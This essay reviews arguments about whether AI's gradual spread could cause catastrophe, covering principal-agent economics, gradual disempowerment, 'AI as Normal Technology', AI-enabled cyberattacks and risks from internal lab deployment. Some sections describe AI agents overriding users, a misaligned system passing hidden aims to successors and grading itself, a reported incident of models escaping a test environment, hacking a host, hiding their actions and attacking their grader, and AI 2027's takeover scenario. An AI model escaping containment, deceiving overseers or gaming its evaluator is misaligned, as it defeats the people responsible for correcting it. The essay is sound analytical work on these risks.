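The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference between groups can decide how far this kind of process spreads. In his model of a riot, each of 100 people joins once enough others have. One person will start alone, another joins after one person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins draws in the next, until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other to join first needs two instead, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost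 identical, and nobody could have predicted the difference from the average person's attitude. If AI systems behaved like this, a long record of isolated incidents would not show that a general revolt was impossible.

Ngo thought that AI systems would find it much harder to act together if each were about as powerful as a company rather than a country. Acting together could be easier if many of them were copies of one model, because the copies might reach the same decision without communicating. Language models do often make the same mistakes, but that isn't evidence that they share aims.

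### What economists know about agents

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects that Christiano's scenario conflicts with what economists know about delegation. In economics, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, as a manager does for shareholders. Agents know things their principals don't, and what they gain from this is called an agency rent. If a repair takes two hours and the mechanic can bill for three, the rent is the pay for the extra hour.

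Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that such rents probably grow in proportion to the work. If AI produces 100 units of value and keeps 10, people get 90. If it later produces 1,000 and keeps 100, people get 900, so they are better off even though they lose more to their agents. Delegation would end in disaster only if the losses grew much faster than the gains, and Hanson knows of nothing in a very large literature that supports this. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and still find that rents are modest. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old king would do better with stupid advisers than with smart ones.

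Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents, and he said that it did not. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and use them later to gain control. In the example, the risk depends on what the systems eventually do with the 100 units they keep. Principal-agent theory can be used to measure the rents an agent collects, but not to predict whether the agent will use them against its employer.

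They also found that economists have rarely studied agents more capable than their principals. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they had identified only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Hanson replied that critics can say that any theory's assumptions don't match the case at hand, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show why.

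Hanson argues convincingly that smarter agents need not leave people worse off, but his argument is less reassuring about agents that fail together. He says delegation is harder when agents can coordinate easily and when their actions are hidden from each other as well as from the principal. Both conditions could hold in an economy where AI monitors AI. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* adds that Hanson considered how dangerous AI agents would be on average, which doesn't settle how likely a dangerous one is.

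Competition could help people by keeping AI systems from becoming rich. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of a system, so Carlier and Davidson think that competition might keep rents low. They also suggest studying palace guards who killed their kings, since AI systems may resemble those guards more than they resemble ordinary employees.

Researchers have since begun to apply the economics of agency to real AI systems. In a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their user's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined some kinds of deception that AI researchers now worry about. This supports Hanson's view that the old theory is useful, but the paper uses the theory to explain why AI agents might secretly work against people.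 Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, and compared doing so to worrying about cars in the year 1000. That view looks wrong now that companies let AI agents make payments.

### Losing control without an enemy

People could also lose control permanently even if no AI sought power and nothing suddenly broke down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

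1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an economy or a state already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
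5. Harm in one area spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may lose the power to change course, and eventually even the means to survive.

The second step is the most original. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) summarises it as the claim that institutions serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them.

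| | Why it needs people now | How AI could weaken the tie | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending | AI does the work and makes more of the buying and investment decisions | Land and energy go to other uses, and necessities become too expensive |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI writes, selects and spreads ideas | Ideas that harm people can last |
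| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI runs offices and police | Governments have less reason to listen, and protest stops working |

The three could normally correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also work in the other direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Solving one problem may also make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

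None of this requires a hostile AI. In an invented example, a farmer tells an AI system to get the best return on the land. Wheat earns $1,000 a hectare and a data centre offers $50,000, so the system recommends leasing to the data centre, and the farmer agrees. Thousands of other farmers do the same, and bread becomes expensive even though every AI system has done what its owner asked. Hungry workers could have gone on strike in the past, but striking no longer gives them leverage because nobody needs their work.

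The process could also be pleasant for a long time. Suppose people's incomes grow by 3 percent a year, while economic activity that AI directs for other purposes starts at 1 percent of those incomes and grows by 20 percent a year. After 30 years the two are about equal, and people are more than twice as rich. After 45 years people are nearly four times as rich as at the start, but they direct less than a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need.

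In Christiano's argument, diffusion makes misaligned AI more dangerous, whereas in this one diffusion itself causes the harm, because replacing people removes their influence. This argument is therefore a more direct answer to whether AI's spread could lead to catastrophe, but it depends heavily on the claim that people would lose their power once they stopped being useful.

### Owners, voters and courts

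Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that claim. If AI does all the work, all the income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

Taxes on owners could raise large sums in this scenario. In a simple example, an economy produces 100 units, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. AI then makes it ten times as large and ends all wages, so owners receive 1,000. A 20 percent tax would raise 200, twice what the whole economy used to produce. There would be plenty for everyone, provided that the state kept collecting the tax and sharing it out.

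Kulveit argued in a published reply that property and taxes both rely on the state to enforce them, so people would depend on the state more than ever. Another defender of the paper added that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, which would no longer be possible once AI runs most of the economy.

People can keep their rights when their work is no longer needed. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet they own property, vote and can go to court, and governments in rich democracies usually treat them well. But working people support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and the judges and police officers who protect pensioners' rights are also people. No society has yet tested whether people would keep those rights if AI replaced the workers, the judges and the police.

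The closest historical parallels may be states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments with oil money need their citizens less and so become less accountable to them. The evidence for this is disputed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on natural resources did not make countries more authoritarian over the long run. Oil therefore doesn't reliably destroy working institutions. However, even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order.

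Kulveit also compares people's future position to that of the British king, who can't control the taxes that officials still collect in his name. One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many English nobles supported. The objection is a good one because kings lost their power to people who wanted it, which looks more like a hostile takeover than a slow drift.

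Davidson's strongest point is that the leaders of a few countries and companies would control the most powerful AI, and if it was honest, it would warn them that they were about to lose control. They would have strong reason to listen and would need to negotiate with few others. A critic in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar argument, that people would ask their AI advisers which arrangements would disempower them and avoid those.

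In the two discussions, the paper's defenders answered that leaders already ignore good advice. They added that an AI system working for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's, and that the minister might end up approving whatever it recommends. They also argued that a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Suppose two rival countries would both prefer to keep people in charge of their armies, but AI makes decisions faster. Each may hand over control because it can't verify that the other hasn't. One of the paper's authors wrote that the main question is how much rivals would have to give up to cooperate, and that "if it's cheap we might be fine".

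Davidson thinks a small group of people is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He accepts that a milder form of misalignment could lead to gradual disempowerment, for example if AI systems flattered people and played down distant risks because customers preferred it.

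His objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone would lose control, including presidents and the owners of AI companies. They give much less reason to think that other people would keep control. If a tiny elite ruled, humans would still literally be in control, but a person with no work, vote or property that counted might not notice any difference from a world in which all humans had lost control.

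### Whether human influence is already falling

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence by tracking workers' share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the money that AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how much popular writing and music people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex to understand.

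Workers' share of US national income had stayed near 60 percent for over a century when the paper appeared. Business surveys also suggest that AI had barely begun to replace workers by early 2026, since few executives reported any effect on employment. Neither finding shows that replacement will stop at this early stage. The surveys would also miss a manager who keeps their job but approves every AI recommendation without reading it.

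A fall in people's influence is hard to measure without a reliable starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the original paper may overstate how well institutions serve people now. If so, people may already be less able to notice a problem and organise a response than the argument assumes.

Forecasts differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result. Christiano wrote in the comments on his essay that in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and neither is based on a measurement of human influence.

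Rising wages would not settle the question. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow as AI spreads and then collapse before AI can do everything. This could happen in an invented economy with 100 workers and 400 machines that work at the same pace as people. Each unit of output takes a year of work, divided equally among ten tasks.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Pay per worker |
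|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Seven of ten | 333 | About 3.3 |
| Nine of ten | 500 | 1 |

When machines can do seven tasks, they are plentiful and workers are scarce, so workers can demand nearly all of the extra output. When machines can do nine, the last task needs only 50 workers. The other 50 have to compete with machines, which pulls everyone's pay down to what it costs to hire a machine. Wages would more than triple before they fell, so someone tracking only wages would see no sign of trouble until machines could already do almost everything.

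## The case that gradual adoption limits catastrophic risk

Christiano and Kulveit's group describe economies in which AI takes over work faster than people can correct its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt this will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost every industry. They think AI's benefits and dangers come mainly from its use, so slow adoption would give people time to deal with the dangers. They consider this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

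### Invention, application and adoption

The essay divides technological change into stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find better methods, such as large language models | Limited computing power, and a habit of crowding around the same popular ideas |
| Application | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors, slow real-world testing, and know-how that nobody has written down |
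| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Old habits, the need to reorganise work, and laws that have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but exams mostly test knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work depends on judgement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the program AlphaZero with Waymo's cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, while Waymo's cars took about 20 years to develop because each step required trials on real roads.

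Adoption can take decades. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners had gained little by electrifying their existing plants. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that their conclusion would hold however fast laboratories invented new methods, because those methods would still have to pass through the slower stages. Their critics dispute this point most. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will become so capable that the speed limits no longer matter. *AI is not normal technology* makes the narrower objection that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not remain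 so.

### Why safety-critical industries adopt slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. In the essay, they attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because the more complicated a model is, the harder it is to predict how it will behave outside testing.

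A tool from the health-software company Epic shows the difficulty. It predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already spotted.

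Regulators also slow adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow adoption to remain normal wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

The essay's evidence is weaker for the industries that matter most for catastrophe. The 50 uses concern decisions about individuals, not the control of valves or power lines. The Epic case also counts partly against the argument, since hospitals were using the tool before its faults became known. A government can also decide to speed up adoption. In 2025 the essay found no sign that rivalry between the United States and China had caused a rush to adopt AI carelessly. China has since set targets for 2027 that include using AI to control industrial processes, although the targets don't show that factories will adopt it carelessly.

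### Learning from small failures

Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor give driverless cars as an example. Uber, which had a reputation for lax safety, had to sell its driverless-car unit. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which was more cautious and has continued to learn from its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to commercial success.

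Unsafe companies don't always lose business. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because passengers and workers were the ones harmed in accidents. Regulation ended this practice by making the companies bear the cost of accidents. The 2010 flash crash likewise led to new limits on automated trading.

The method works best when people can quickly tell what caused the harm. After a car crash, investigators can usually identify the faulty part. Social media is the essay's own counterexample, because researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. If a power-grid model slightly weakened its operators' skills each year, the harm would be similarly hard to identify.

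Gradual release also exposes faults while few people depend on a system. How much it helps depends on the rate of growth. If use grows steadily by a factor of g each year, all the experience gathered so far equals this many years at the present scale (ln is the natural logarithm):

past experience = 1 ÷ ln g

If use of an AI system grows steadily by 20 percent a year, all its past use equals about five and a half years of use at the current scale. If use grows tenfold a year, the total equals about five months, so a fault that takes a year to appear would usually show up after the system had become far more common. The number of published tools for AI agents grew 36-fold in the 13 months to February 2026. If their use grew equally fast, all past experience with them would equal less than four months of use at the current scale.

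Delaying adoption could create the same shortage of experience. A country might bar its utilities from using AI for ten years while laboratories keep improving it, then lift the ban because its neighbours' utilities have become much cheaper to run. If its utilities then all installed powerful systems within a year or two, none of their engineers would have seen one fail, and no inspector would know what to check. A country that had spent those ten years testing weak advisory systems would be better prepared.

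Gradual adoption gives people experience of working with AI. That is a good reason to try AI where mistakes do little harm, but not to hurry it into control rooms. As people gain this experience, they also lose practice at working without AI. Engineers who know how a weak model fails may come to trust a stronger one that fails differently. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of an economy full of AI agents. People who see such incidents every week may stop treating them as warnings.

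### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call the first approach resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They call the second nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. It includes licences for developers, bans on open-weight models and limits on chip exports.

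One objection to nonproliferation is that enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. The other is that it would encourage monoculture, because more products would depend on each of the few permitted models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

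They also doubt that developers can build a model that refuses every harmful request. An attacker who wants to trick an employee can ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Spam filters and browser warnings work whoever wrote the message. The essay groups measures for resilience into four kinds:

- protecting institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets
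- building knowledge and skills, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders to adopt AI
- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators.

The first three would help no matter how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course.

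### What the authors have revised

In a September 2025 companion guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said the core of their thesis is an account of how technology affects society, not any particular forecast. They called this account a very weak claim that many people already accept. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful for predicting how dangerous AI will be.

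Kapoor and Narayanan made a more important clarification in 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers might justify drastic action. They answered that their views on jobs and on misuse had always rested on separate arguments. Slow adoption limits the effect on jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. The danger from attackers depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders.

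In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, but a year later they warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They still think society can adapt, because it has done so before. When the first worms spread, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better browsers, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes a similar history in the 2000s, when attackers used hacking tools but defenders also adopted them to test their own systems.

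Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Testing models before release needs relatively little justification by this standard, and they accept that it could give defenders more time. But they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions can't replace resilience. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to work well together, and that the US government has often failed at this.

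### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains how a short delay could still be valuable. She distinguishes the most advanced models from models that reach a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model costs more each year, so governments can watch the few companies able to afford it. But once a model can do something dangerous, the cost of building another that can do the same falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

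Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by improving tests, which reveals the danger earlier, and by delaying the release of open models, which postpones the ability's spread.

Toner suggests ways to prepare during the buffer that need not involve AI, including training infrastructure operators, planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

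Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, or that several dangers could arrive at once. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that try to take control, because humans have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

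### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried a version of this strategy in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair their software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

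Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about a month. Techzine's *Anthropic’s Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The slow part was now the work people had to do after a flaw was found, which was to confirm it, tell whoever maintained the software, and write and distribute a repair.

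The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, criticised Anthropic for withholding details, and disputed that Mythos was better at this work than other models. The first criticism is the most serious for the argument about time to adapt, because finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed.

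Repairs did speed up later in the year. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers worldwide, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update. These figures cover far more than Glasswing, so they don't show how many of its 10,000 flaws remain unfixed. But they are good evidence that AI can help defenders repair software at scale.

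### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In an NCSC post on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and break in. Security teams originally built such frameworks to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

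Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the frameworks used in these attacks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC found that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they are noisy.

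This supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Known defences still work, and AI hadn't given the attackers any ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the NCSC can count only the attacks it learns about, and quiet ones are harder to notice. Its report also doesn't establish how much the total number of attacks rose, because some attackers may have switched tools.

But the finding about good practice is also worrying. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the victims had years to take the steps experts recommended and didn't. The attackers had adopted AI faster than many of their victims had adopted basic security, and an AI agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

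Defenders also face an obstacle that attackers don't. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September that an attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because it either gets in or doesn't, whereas a defending AI has no such signal. A defending AI's mistakes can also disrupt the system it is protecting; a repair might cut off remote access for a whole company, for example. Chismon therefore thinks a person still has to weigh each defensive action, and he recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

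Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, told Computer Weekly that cyberattacks have so far caused harm but not catastrophe, partly because code useful for attack could usually be used for defence too. He thinks AI puts that in doubt, and he worries most about powerful tools reaching new attackers.

### Utilities and small manufacturers

Glasswing's partners included some of the world's richest companies. A small waterworks benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, but only after the waterworks installs the patch. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours. That is difficult for a plant that has to interrupt production first, and impossible for an old controller whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

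A simple model shows how much a buffer for repairs matters. Suppose an organisation repairs half of its remaining known weaknesses every h months. After a buffer of t months, the share still unrepaired is (1/2)^(t/h). The repair times are hypothetical.

| Organisation | Months to repair half | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
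| Small utility | 12 | 71% | 50% |
| Small utility with outside help | 3 | 25% | 6% |

A six-month delay gives the large company nearly all the time it needs, but the small utility has barely started its repairs by then. Doubling the delay still leaves half of the utility's weaknesses open. Outside help that makes repairs four times as fast reduces the utility's weaknesses much more, so funding poorly funded operators may be more useful than restricting access for extra months.

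Britain's experience suggests that such operators are far behind. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that infrastructure operators need to make more use of the available help and invest much more.

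Giving these operators an AI tool that finds flaws could even backfire. The NCSC warns that security may get worse if a team has no way to sort and repair what the tool finds, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Britain plans to go further with Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government and infrastructure networks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. A specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK asked how automatic repair would work in practice, given that the NCSC blames many attacks on outdated systems and late updates.

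A small manufacturer can rent its email, accounts and storage from a large cloud company, which can repair the software for every customer at once. Utilities with old equipment often lack this advantage. But the protection comes from the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid. A small firm may have to choose between its own poorly maintained computers and a well-maintained service whose failures affect every customer at once.

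### Whether software agents spread more quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that unreliability was a major barrier to useful AI agents. They also argued that even when a tool is available instantly, adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. A factory had to move its machines to benefit from electricity. But an agent that operates a web browser can use the programs a firm already has, so the firm may not have to reorganise before giving it a task.

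The evidence is mixed, since tools for agents have multiplied but most business use of AI remains light. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that trying out an agent in a sales team is very different from letting one run a power station. Companies may also adopt AI more slowly after accidents like the one at PocketOS.

Still, an agent needs only the right permissions to become dangerous, and a manager can grant those in an afternoon. A coding agent that can delete a hosting customer's data doesn't need regulatory approval the way a new medical device does. Safety-critical work adopts AI slowly only if somebody recognises the work as critical. An office agent may start doing such work without anyone noticing when an employee connects it to the system that orders chlorine for a waterworks.

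### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning from failure requires survivors who can apply the lesson and small failures that resemble the large one. Minor car crashes, for instance, do not reveal a flaw that stops a whole fleet at once.

Engineers can learn from near misses. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied events at nuclear power stations that could have led to a damaged reactor core. If a station loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, analysts estimate the chance that the other would have failed too. The event then counts as a serious warning even though nobody was hurt. Utilities could treat AI errors the same way, for example by estimating what a wrong chemical dose would have done if the shut-off had also failed. This method works when engineers know the steps that lead to disaster, but there is no agreed list of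 the steps by which AI could cause a permanent loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies won't give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that steals when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for a system that misunderstands its instructions, because it will misunderstand minor ones too, but much less convincing for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power, like the embezzler in Christiano's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

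"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years before any impact, while researchers have no equally reliable way to measure what an AI system would do with power it doesn't yet have.

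Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. They acknowledge that a very large company could cause a disaster before its bad safety record drove it out of business, for instance if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming so dominant.

Resilience works better than trial and error against failures that happen only once, because a town can store water and practise manual control without knowing what will go wrong. Such preparations could limit a collapse of essential services to a few very bad weeks. They would do little against AI systems that remained in control afterwards and kept people from rebuilding.

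## Scenarios in which the danger starts inside AI laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on hospitals, utilities and factories taking years to adopt a new technology. An AI laboratory can use a new model the day training ends, because it has no customer to persuade and its staff already know how to use the model. Some researchers therefore think that AI's spread through the economy is secondary. They expect the decisive danger to come from AI that builds better AI, before most industries have changed much.

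### Models that only their makers use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. Apollo worries most that a misaligned system doing AI research could escape its developers' control, or that a company could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

The first scenario could happen in stages. Suppose a laboratory has an AI system write the training code for its next model, choose the data and grade the results. If the system has aims that its developers didn't intend, it could pass them on to the new model and give it good grades. The new model then does the same work on its own successor, with more skill and less human checking. After a few rounds, AI would have designed the latest model and produced the test results that people read about it,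 possibly before the company had sold any copies.

Most safety testing comes too late to catch dangers that start inside the laboratory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that laboratories' safety policies concentrate on testing models before public release, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks this approach suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

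Counts of deployed systems would miss the danger too. A business survey would count a laboratory that runs 100,000 copies of an unreleased model as a single firm, and only the laboratory's staff would be using the model. Training compute is a better warning sign because it doesn't depend on customers, although it is open to interpretation how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer never sells. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them.

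An incident in 2026 showed that a model can cause harm outside a laboratory without any customer using it. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and reached the internet. About 700 agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. OpenAI then paused parts of its development of new models (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

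The incident is good evidence that harm can start in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that such harm could be catastrophic, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

### How AI research could speed itself up

In "recursive self-improvement", AI systems develop better AI systems, which then make further improvements. The fastest version needs only better software. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more or smarter AI systems as researchers on its existing chips, and those systems look for still better algorithms.

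Whether this accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. Let r be the number of times that quality doubles when the total effort so far doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling of quality takes this many times as long as the one before:

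2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | 17 months |
| 1 | The same time as the last | 30 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 15½ years |

Estimates from past research suggest that r has a good chance of being above one, though it could be below. These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast, since the three rows describe very different outcomes. Even with a high r, progress would eventually slow, because researchers have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips.

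Amodei believes that the process has begun. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. He accepts that models can't yet do this without people (BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that the feasibility of the loop is very uncertain.

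Laboratories also need the rest of the economy more than this view implies. They buy chips partly with money from customers, and from investors who expect more customers. If businesses stopped adopting AI, the laboratories would probably have to slow down.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research and make it ten times as fast. They then create Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the company finds signs of this. The story then splits into two endings.

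In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese competitor is close behind. Its AI cites the competition as a reason to deploy it ever more widely, which people already wanted to do. The United States uses the AI to industrialise rapidly and manufacture robots. The AI turns on people only when there are enough robots. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

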